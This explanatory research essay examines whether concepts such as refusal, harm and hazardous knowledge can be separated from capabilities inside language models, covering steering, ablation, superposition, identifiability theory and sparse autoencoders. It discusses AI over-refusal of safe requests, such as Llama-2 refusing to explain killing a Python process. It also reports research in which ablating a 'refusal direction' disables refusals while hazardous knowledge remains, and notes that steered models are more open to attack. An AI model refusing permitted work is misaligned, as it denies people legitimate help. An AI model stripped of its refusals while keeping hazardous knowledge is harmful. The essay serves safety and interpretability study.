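# Can safety-relevant concepts be separated from capabilities inside neural networks?

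## What it means to separate a concept from a capability

Developers train a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants, in stages. It first learns to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones, but this training sometimes makes the model decline a safe request because it resembles an unsafe one. Researchers call this over-refusal, or false refusal. For example, in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) asked Meta's Llama-2 model "How do I kill a Python process?", which to a programmer means stopping a running program. The model declined to explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

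An engineer who wants to remove the mistake needs the repaired model to write Python as well as before and still decline to help kill a person, the unsafe counterpart that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote for the Python question in *XSTest*. The engineer could retrain the model or edit its internal state directly, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did for similar questions in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. Either way, success depends on whether the mistake has internal structure separate from that of true refusal and coding skill. Developers face the same problem when they want to remove a harmful disposition or hazardous knowledge. Researchers call two concepts entangled when they share structure, so that changing one tends to change the other. Disentanglement is the absence of such sharing, though the word covers several different properties.

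### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, works on each token separately. For the token at position i:

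x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Each component adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token. By the middle of the stack, these vectors must contain everything the model has computed so far about "kill" and "Python", because the later layers have no other input.

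Most of the editing methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. The direction is a unit vector r, and the projection rᵀx measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation x. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle rather than along a single line. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, so it supports few conclusions. Evidence that one concept is a direction at one layer of one model does not show that the same is true of another concept, layer or model.

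Whether a concept can be detected in a network depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones in its activations only 62–75% of the time, but classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% accuracy. The activations did encode the board, but by player rather than by color. An engineer looking for "false refusal" may have the same problem, because the network may not divide requests up that way.

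The number of dimensions also limits separation. A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, and networks appear to represent more features than that, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a sum h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d, where each fᵢ is the strength of a feature and wᵢ its direction. Reading along wᵢ then returns fᵢ plus interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. For d unit directions in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features sum to at least d(d − m)/m. With twice as many features as dimensions, the average is at least 1 per feature, which equals the squared length of the feature's own direction. A network can spread this overlap thinly across thousands of other features, and it matters little as long as few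 features are active at once.

The smallest case in Shi and colleagues' survey stores two independent on-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear reader decodes a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It errs only when both are on, which happens with probability p² if each is on with probability p. No linear reader can account for more than half of either feature's variation, however rare the features are. This kind of storage is efficient but hard to edit, because increasing h to strengthen f₁ also erases f₂.

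### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations over each set, subtract, and scale the result to unit length:

v = mean of x over set A − mean of x over set B,  r = v / ‖v‖

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer and each template token after the instruction, they subtracted the model's average activation on the harmless instructions from its average on the harmful ones. They kept the resulting vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added. The subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common on average, so if the harmful prompts also differ in topic or tone, the vector includes those differences too. Arditi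 and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might stand for "harm" or "danger".

With a direction in hand, there are two basic edits. Steering adds a multiple α of it to the activation, and ablation removes the activation's component along it:

steering: x′ = x + αr

ablation: x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

Arditi and colleagues steer at one layer but ablate at every layer and token, so that no component can write the direction back in.

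A two-dimensional example shows how editing one concept can change another. Let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0), and let the direction for a second concept, such as Python programming, be c = (0.5, 0.866), at 60 degrees to r. An activation that contains only the programming concept, at strength 4, is x = 4c = (2, 3.464). Its projection on r is 2, so a refusal detector gives a positive reading even though no refusal is present. Ablating r leaves (0, 3.464), whose projection on c is 3, so the programming concept has lost a quarter of its strength. Steering the original activation with α = 2 gives (4, 3.464), whose projection on c is 5, so adding refusal has also strengthened the programming concept.

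If an activation contains only the second concept, at an angle θ to the first, ablating the first removes a fraction cos²θ of the second, while steering by α along the first shifts the second by α cos θ. At 80 degrees, ablation removes only 3% of the second concept, but steering still shifts it by 17% of the amount added. A slight overlap therefore affects the second concept less under ablation than under steering.

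### Three senses of disentanglement

The oldest sense is statistical: the factors vary independently. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, review a field built largely on this idea, in which each variable inside a model should respond to one factor behind the data and stay relatively constant as the others change. A standard test set shows a coloured object in a room and varies six factors, among them the object's shape, its size and the colour of the wall. The world is seldom so tidy. In another example from the same survey, a lamp shines on a swinging pendulum, and the position of the lamp and the angle of the pendulum together fix the shadow. Shadow and pendulum are different things, yet they do not vary independently. (Even where factors are independent, a theorem shows that independence alone cannot tell a learner which factors they are.)

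In the geometric sense, two concepts are disentangled if their directions r and c are orthogonal (rᵀc = 0), which depends on the inner product used to measure angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) restates a framework in which two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. In this framework, causally separable concepts have approximately orthogonal directions under an inner product chosen for that purpose. Steering often relies on the reverse inference, that concepts with orthogonal directions can be changed separately. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which orthogonal directions prevent interference, so steering can be lossless. Measured orthogonality is weaker evidence of separability than it looks because, as Lee and colleagues point out,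 even random directions are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

The engineer cares about the functional sense, in which two concepts are separate if intervening on one leaves the other unchanged. Researchers can test this inside the network or in its output. For tests inside the network, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations the same at every layer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tests the output. It steers one behaviour at a time and uses a judge model to score every response on 67 behaviours, which gives a matrix of how steering each behaviour affects the others.

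None of the three senses implies another. The two features in h = f₁ − f₂ are statistically independent by construction, but they lie in exactly opposite directions and editing one disturbs the other, so statistical independence guarantees neither orthogonality nor functional separation. Orthogonality does not guarantee statistical independence either. A network could store the pendulum's angle and the length of its shadow along perpendicular axes, and the two would still vary together.

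Orthogonality also doesn't guarantee functional separation. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means refusal direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Ablating one direction leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at the point of the edit, but later nonlinear layers compute new activations from the altered ones, and this can change that component.

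Functional separation is also possible without orthogonality. In the earlier example of two concepts at 60 degrees, suppose the next layer reads the programming concept along (0, 1.155) instead of along c. This direction is perpendicular to r, so the reading is 4 before the edit and stays 4 after ablating or adding refusal. The arithmetic does not depend on how often the two concepts occur together in text, so functional separation does not require statistical independence either. Although a linear reader cannot cancel all the interference when there are more features than dimensions, the example shows that the angle between two directions is only a guide to the damage an edit does, which has to be measured by experiment.

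### Behaviour, judgement and knowledge

The model may refuse the Python request because it classifies it as harmful, or it may classify the request as harmless and refuse anyway because of the word "kill". The first is an error of classification and the second an error of behaviour, so they call for different edits. Llama-2's replies suggest that the second occurs. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the model fully refused 24 of 25 XSTest questions set in an explicitly safe context, such as a video game, although Röttger and colleagues note that it mostly recognised the context. However, the wording of a reply is poor evidence about internal states, so a proper test has to examine the activations.

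Knowledge is another target, distinct from refusal. A model that declines to explain how to culture a virus may still know how. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) examines this using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, with and without the answer options. The model refused a substantial share of the questions without options but hardly any with them. When given options, it was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused without them as on those it never refused.

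The activations followed the same pattern. Their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11–0.12 on questions that the model mostly refused in open form. It was under 0.04 when the same questions came with multiple-choice options, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts. Removing the refusal direction hardly changed which letters the model chose. For this model, at least, one can remove refusal and leave the hazardous knowledge in place. The results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, were too noisy to confirm the geometry. Unlearning, the reverse task, aims to remove the knowledge in a "forget set" and keep the knowledge in a "retain set". A body of knowledge consists of many facts, so there is no particular reason to expect it to lie along one direction, as a behaviour might.

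### Measuring collateral damage

Collateral damage is the loss of abilities or safe behaviours that an intervention should have left intact. Researchers mostly look for it with a few standard measures.

| Measure | What it scores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects | Changes in free-form answers and in refusal |
| GSM8K | School-level mathematics word problems | Skills other than short numerical reasoning |
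| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular falsehoods | The difference between lost truthfulness and lost caution |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts ordinary text | Rare failures, which disappear in the average |
| KL divergence | How far next-token probabilities move from the original model's | Whether a shift is for the worse; anything outside the sampled prompts and tokens |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, with 200 unsafe contrasts | Subtler over-refusal in newer models |
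| OR-Bench | 80,000 machine-written prompts that look unsafe, with a hard subset of about 1,000 and 600 toxic prompts | Errors in its own "safe" labels |

None of these tests programming, so the engineer with the Python problem would have to add a coding benchmark.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each successive token, so lower is better. The KL divergence between the original next-token distribution P and the edited one Q is Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t. In their work on false refusal, Wang and colleagues discard any candidate vector that produces a KL divergence above 0.2 at the first token of the response. This filter is quick, but it cannot detect an answer that starts normally and goes wrong later.

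Arditi and colleagues got typical results on these tests. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3 70B lowered its MMLU score from 79.9 to 79.8 and its GSM8K score from 91.2 to 90.8. Its TruthfulQA score fell more, from 61.8 to 59.5, and TruthfulQA scores fell for the other models too. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because TruthfulQA's questions on conspiracies and stereotypes come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. That cannot fully explain the drop, because some of it came from using an imprecise direction and was avoidable. In Gemma 2 9B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the difference-in-means direction cut TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating a direction trained to leave harmless responses unchanged cut it only to 56.7.

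A steady MMLU score is weak evidence of safety. Epifantsev and colleagues' experiment suggests this is partly because the multiple-choice format barely engages refusal, so a model could lose its refusals altogether and score the same. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed scores on MMLU and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA by less than 5%, while attacks on the steered models succeeded more often. MMLU does detect cruder damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points when it steered towards honesty, but largely preserved the model's abilities when it steered towards compassion. The honesty version went wrong because neutral tokens fell on the wrong side of its threshold and received an unnecessary correction.

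Over-refusal benchmarks can be too easy, or can include harmful prompts labelled as safe. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* because newer models such as Llama-3-70B already answered nearly all of XSTest properly. They had one language model rewrite toxic prompts into harmless ones and three others vote on whether the results were safe. *DDOR* (2026) tested that filter on 300 prompts and found that it passed 28% of the harmful ones as safe, where Cui and colleagues had estimated 16%. If one rewritten prompt in ten is toxic before filtering, as Cui and colleagues assume in their own calculation, about 3% of the final set would be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, which consists of prompts that several leading models refused, because some of those refusals will have been correct. An edit that makes a model answer more of these prompts may therefore make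 it less safe.

The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused more safe prompts than the European model Teuken-7B on OR-Bench (11.1% vs. 4.6%) but fewer on XSTest (4.2% vs. 11.1%).

Over-refusal scores mean little without a matching score for harmful compliance, and studies conflict on how the two are related. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and over-refusing safe ones. Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). The two studies used different models, and the first used a hard subset of prompts, which may account for much of the gap. Neither correlation shows whether the two behaviours share a mechanism within a model, since a correlation across models may reflect how cautious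 each developer chose to be.

Even counting refusals takes some care. Many studies search the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but Arditi and colleagues note that this does not show whether the rest of the response is coherent or harmful. Classifiers that detect harmful content miss over-refusal because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, they correctly label the refusal of a harmless question "safe". The two language models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36).

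Recent work tests for a wider range of side effects. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested an activation edit on instruction following and emotional intelligence as well as on knowledge and mathematics. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 metrics, including fluency, task abilities, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attack. Some steering methods that beat plain prompting on an earlier, narrower benchmark lost their overall advantage once the comparison counted these side effects. Even a broad set of metrics can miss a side effect if the test prompts give the affected behaviour no chance to appear. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* therefore pools several kinds of context.

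## What theory says about recovering separate concepts

An engineer who wants to edit a concept must first find it in the network. Statisticians have long studied a general form of this problem, in which hidden factors generate the data and a learner tries to recover them. For requests to a chatbot, two of these factors might be the topic and the harm an answer could do. The factors are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering or rescaling. If they are not identifiable, a learner can fit the data perfectly with factors that each mix topic and harm.

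### Two explanations of the same data

The best-known negative result is Theorem 1 of *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). It assumes at least two independent hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with joint density p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ). Each observation x is drawn from p(x | z), and the learner sees only x. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the factor space to itself such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet each new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere (∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j).

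Each such f gives a second explanation of the data, in which the factors are ẑ = f(z) and an observation is generated by undoing f and then proceeding as before. Both explanations produce every x with the same probability, but a representation that separates the factors of one must mix the factors of the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinitely many observations.

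The simplest case is a rotation, which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, also use as an illustration. Let z₁ be how harmful a request is and z₂ how technical it is, and suppose that both are independent standard normal variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. The new factors are therefore also independent standard normal variables, and observing x gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

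Choosing the wrong pair leads to faulty edits. Suppose a learner settles on ẑ, and an engineer mistakes ẑ₂ for harmfulness and sets it to zero. A request with z = (2, 0), which is harmful and of average technicality, has ẑ = (1.41, 1.41). The edit changes this to (1.41, 0), which corresponds to z = (1, −1). The request keeps half its harmfulness and becomes less technical.

A plain rotation works only for normal variables with equal variances. If the factors are uniform, for example, their joint distribution fills a square, and a tilted square is a different distribution. Locatello and colleagues deal with other distributions by converting them to normal ones and back:

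1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that a standard normal variable has at that percentile.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the factors. Because A has no zero entries, every new factor depends on every old one. Infinitely many such matrices exist.

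The theorem applies to a learner that has no labels and makes no assumptions about the data. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a method with suitable built-in preferences (inductive biases) could exploit. The proof also covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. Most importantly for safety work, the theorem does not rule out finding a single concept that has labels. If people rated a sample of the requests for harmfulness, the ratings would vary with z₁ and not with z₂, but would correlate equally with ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. The engineer would then know that neither ẑ₁ nor ẑ₂ is harmfulness.

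To test whether existing methods could still find the right factors in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. They ran six methods for encouraging disentanglement on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each method. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

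Quantities computable without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably pick out the good runs. Copying the best settings from one data set to another did little better, producing a model that matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59% of the time, compared with about half by chance. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the study to over 14,000 models in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) and found that the metrics disagree about which representations are disentangled. These were small networks trained on toy images, so the percentages do not carry over to language models. But the results show that the problem described by the theorem arises in practice, since models trained on the same objective and data learned different factors.

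### What makes factors identifiable

The classical result of independent component analysis (ICA) is that a learner can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if the factors are not normally distributed. When the mixture is nonlinear, the learner needs information beyond independence. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) recounts that several groups used an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the earlier values of a time series, which the learner observes along with the data x. The factors must be independent once u is fixed.

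Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general version. They assume the map from factors to data is one-to-one and that, for each value of u, every factor follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal and many other standard distributions. If the distributions vary enough with u, the learner can recover the factors up to a separate transformation of each one, followed by a linear map. Often that linear map only reorders the factors, so each recovered factor corresponds to one true factor.

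The rotated example shows why this works. Let u record whether a request came from the general public or from a programming forum. Among the public, harmfulness and technicality both have variance 1, as before. On the forum, harmfulness still has variance 1, but technicality has variance 4. The covariance of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ on the forum is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and their correlation is −0.6. The rotated factors are no longer independent given u, so the learner can reject them. The same factors have to fit both groups, which rules out any other mixture that fits the forum requests but not the public's.

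A difference in mean alone would not let the learner reject the rotation. If technicality had a higher mean on the forum but the same variance, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ would stay independent in both groups. Khemakhem and colleagues make this exception for distributions in which only the mean changes.

Useful auxiliary variables are often easy to obtain. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) allow the auxiliary variable u to be the time index, the history of a series or any other available information. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs of data x and u from pairs with a randomly shuffled u.

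Interventions are even more informative. Suppose an experimenter can change z₁ while holding the other factors fixed, and the map from factors to activations is linear. Changing z₁ then moves the average activation exactly along the direction of z₁, so difference-in-means finds that direction. The paired XSTest prompts about killing a Python process and killing a person are an imperfect intervention because they differ in topic as well as harm.

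The experimenter does not need to know which factor changed. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, describe earlier work where pairs of observations that differ in a known number of factors were enough to learn disentangled representations. The single-cell paper relies on a related kind of sparsity, in which a change of conditions shifts only a few of the mechanisms behind the data.

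### When the factors are correlated

Harm and topic are correlated. For example, questions about toxins are more often harmful than questions about gardening. When factors are correlated, the usual methods for separating them favour models that mix the factors over models that separate them.

Suppose a request's harmfulness, z₁, and the amount of biology in it, z₂, are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. A model with one independent factor for each would too often generate very harmful requests that contain little biology. Its average log-likelihood per request would be −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats below the best possible. The scaled sum and difference, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, are independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. A model that uses these as its factors fits the data perfectly, although each factor mixes harm and biology.

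Träuble and colleagues prove the general result. When the true factors are correlated, a model with independent factors can reach the best likelihood only if its representation is entangled, provided a smooth invertible map connects the two sets of factors. They also trained 4,260 models on images with correlated factors, such as object size and viewing angle. Among 180 models trained on one strongly correlated dataset, even the most disentangled used one variable mainly for the variation shared by size and angle and another for the smaller variation around it, the same sum-and-difference pattern as in the example. A few labels after training, or paired images during training, could correct this mixing.

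This result is mainly a reason not to separate harm from topic by forcing the two to be independent. It does not show that a transformer must entangle them, because standard language-model training does not impose independent factors. Labels work better, provided the labelled sample includes the rarer combinations, such as harmless questions about toxins and harmful ones about gardening. Removing a concept is harder than identifying it. Even with perfect labels, methods such as LEACE, which erases a labelled concept with a linear projection, must also remove some information about anything correlated with that concept.

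### What identical predictions imply for language models

The theorems so far concern models that generate data from hidden factors. A language model computes an activation from the text and uses it to predict the next token, which leads to a more positive result. Its last step has the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y))

where f(x) is the final activation for the text x and g(y) is a vector that the model stores for the token y. Suppose that a second model, with f̃ and g̃, has the same number of dimensions and gives exactly the same probabilities. Pick a reference token y₀ and write g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). Then log[p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)ᵀg₀(y), and this quantity is the same in both models. Now choose as many tokens as there are dimensions, so that their vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix G. Do the same for the second model with the same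 tokens to get G̃. For every text x,

G f(x) = G̃ f̃(x),  so  f(x) = G⁻¹G̃ f̃(x)

The matrix M = G⁻¹G̃ does not depend on the text, so a single linear map converts every activation of the second model into the corresponding activation of the first. The argument succeeds where unsupervised disentanglement fails because both models must produce the same outputs for thousands of known tokens, and both compute those outputs linearly from the activation.

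*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to earlier work by Roeder and colleagues. The result requires the diversity condition, which says that the activations f(x) and the vectors g₀(y) must each span the whole space. If the vectors g₀(y) span only a plane in a three-dimensional space, the third coordinate of the activations has no effect on any prediction, so two models can differ in that coordinate and still predict the same tokens.

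Marconato and colleagues drop both this condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. They project the activations and token vectors onto the subspaces that affect the token probabilities. Two models then make the same predictions if and only if one invertible linear map relates their projected activations and a matching one relates their projected token vectors. The remaining components can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

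This characterisation also covers some linear properties of a model. For example, a linear probe on the activation for a text may be able to predict how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. Marconato and colleagues show that if such a property depends only on the parts of the activations and token vectors that affect predictions, then either all models with the same predictions have it or none do. The same reasoning would apply to the question "Is this request harmful?"

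The proof assumes that two models share a vocabulary and match exactly on every text, but separately trained models never match exactly. It also treats everything before the final activation as a single function, so it does not constrain the middle layers, where engineers usually edit refusal. The result identifies the space as a whole up to a linear map, but it does not identify any direction in that space as harm or refusal.

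An invertible linear map sends each direction to a direction, but it can change the angles between them. For example, if model A stores refusal along (1, 0) and topic along (0, 1), a text with refusal a and topic b has the activation (a, b). Model B stores the same text as (a + b, b), and its token vectors are adjusted to compensate, so the two models make identical predictions. In B, refusal still lies along (1, 0) but topic lies along (1, 1), so the cosine similarity between the two concepts is 0.71, compared with 0 in A.

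| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (a, b) | (a + b, b) |
| How the model reads refusal | First coordinate | First minus second coordinate |
| Cosine of refusal and topic | 0 | 0.71 |
| Refusal and topic after steering by α along refusal | a + α and b | a + α and b |
| Refusal and topic after ablating refusal | 0 and b | −b and b |

Linear probes can recover a and b exactly in both models, and steering along the refusal direction has the same effect in both. But ablation sets refusal to zero in A and leaves it at −b in B, so B's tendency to refuse then depends on the topic.

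Cosine similarity therefore cannot establish independence by itself, since two models with identical behaviour can have different cosines. This is why the causal framework described earlier uses a specially chosen inner product, and why Wollschläger and colleagues test for independence by ablating directions. Measured angles may still be informative in practice, although the theorem does not guarantee it. Transformers rescale activations by their length between layers, which rules out many of the possible linear maps, and training may favour some of the rest.

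### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour fails to determine a steering vector even within a single model. For a small steering strength α, the model's output scores for the next token (its logits) change approximately linearly:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here v is the steering vector and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v.

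The algebra is correct, but a large null space may not exist. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of activation dimensions, so J could have full rank. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ must lie in its null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary across 200 prompts, not the rank of J. They found substantial variation in only 57–63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116–139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

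Those figures are weak evidence about J. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can show at most 199 dimensions of variation. Later layers may also still use a direction in which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the two spaces coincide.

Their main experiment tests behaviour directly. For each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts and used it to steer the middle layer of each model. They repeated the steering after adding a random perpendicular vector, and scored both sets of outputs with classifiers for the trait. The mean difference, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation), was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The paper treats values below 0.2 as negligible.

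This equivalence means little if the original vector also hardly changed the scores, and Venkatesh and Kurapath give no effect size for steering compared with no steering. Another of their experiments suggests that the effect was small. They extracted a second vector for each trait by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance. Its cosine with the first vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores under the two vectors never differed by more than about 0.25 in Cohen's d. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could equally have returned the opposite vector, which would have the opposite effect in the linear approximation. If these vectors had strongly changed the scores, some of the ten comparisons should have shown a large difference.

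The logits are stronger evidence against the null-space explanation. A vector in the null space would leave them unchanged. When Venkatesh and Kurapath scaled the perpendicular vectors to the length of v, adding them changed the logits by 54–105% as much as steering did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding a vector perpendicular to v shifted the logits 27–53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Most of that gap follows from geometry, because replacing v with a nearly perpendicular vector of the same length changes the activation by about √2 times as much as adding one. That alone would make the shift from adding about 29% smaller. The reduction for Qwen was 27–33%, so its perpendicular vectors appear to have had about as much effect as any other vector of that length.

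The trait scores did not always match either. Across 50 random perpendicular vectors, the mean Cohen's d for sentiment was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. In a test on several kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance would tend to lower it.

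A weaker claim survives these objections, which is that a vector's success on a trait score cannot show that it is the model's only direction for formality, or for refusal. The score is a single number, so in the linear approximation the vectors that change it by a given amount fill a hyperplane, with 4,095 free dimensions in Llama. An engineer can still find a vector that works, and labels still narrow the choice, but the vector's success does not prove what it represents.

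Two vectors with equal effects on the tested prompts may also do different damage elsewhere. The perpendicular vectors changed most trait scores only slightly but moved the logits about as much as steering did, so they could have harmed coding or factual recall without the classifiers' scores showing it. An engineer can also search among equally effective vectors for the least harmful one, much as Wollschläger and colleagues did with their trained refusal direction.

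### When sparse autoencoders recover true features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to find concepts without labelled data. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. It assumes that only a few features are active at once, and this assumption replaces the labels or auxiliary variables in the ICA results. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how strong the assumption has to be.

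Cui, Zhang and colleagues model a network that stores features in superposition, where each feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others. The SAE multiplies the activation by a matrix, sets negative results to zero or keeps only the largest, and reconstructs the activation with the transpose of the same matrix. They prove that as S approaches 1, the best SAE recovers every feature exactly, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. If the dictionary also has as many entries as there are features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the entries. This holds because at most one feature is active at a time in this limit, so no other feature interferes with it.

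Recovery can fail when features are active together. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the network stores the second and third in opposite directions. The activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE recovers the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it gives the strongest feature a low strength and misses the third. If the second feature were harm and the third programming, a request with plenty of both would look slightly harmful and unrelated to programming. In another example, the network stores three features at 120 degrees to one another, and the SAE recovers strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 as 0.3, 0 and 0.

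This simplified model omits the sparsity penalty that many SAEs use and assumes that features are independent, which harm and topic are not. Shi and colleagues also review a positive result, a proof that a variant of the SAE recovers features if activations arise in a particular way. They caution that such theorems apply to a trained network only if the network meets their assumptions, and that the negative results do not show that every trained dictionary fails.

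Part of the difficulty is that an SAE reads features with one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so it may miss information that the activation contains. If the feature directions are known and suitably arranged, an optimisation procedure can recover k active features out of d from about k log(d/k) dimensions, whereas a single linear map that has to work for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as k². None of these results rules out fitting a probe or a difference-in-means direction, which a developer with labels for harm can do without learning a whole dictionary.

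Standard scores are a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested recovery in a toy network whose features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A feature counted as recovered if its direction and that of some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. The matching entry never became active for 2 of 22 recovered features in a well-trained SAE, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded one.

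The failures in the well-trained SAE came from features that the network stored in opposite directions. An entry that points the opposite way from a feature has a perfect cosine match with it if the sign is ignored, but the SAE sets the entry's negative reading to zero. Bal found that such an entry could still steer the feature precisely, even though ablating it had no effect. In a published SAE for the small language model GPT-2, 7 of 83 test concepts had a matching entry, and one of those entries never became active.

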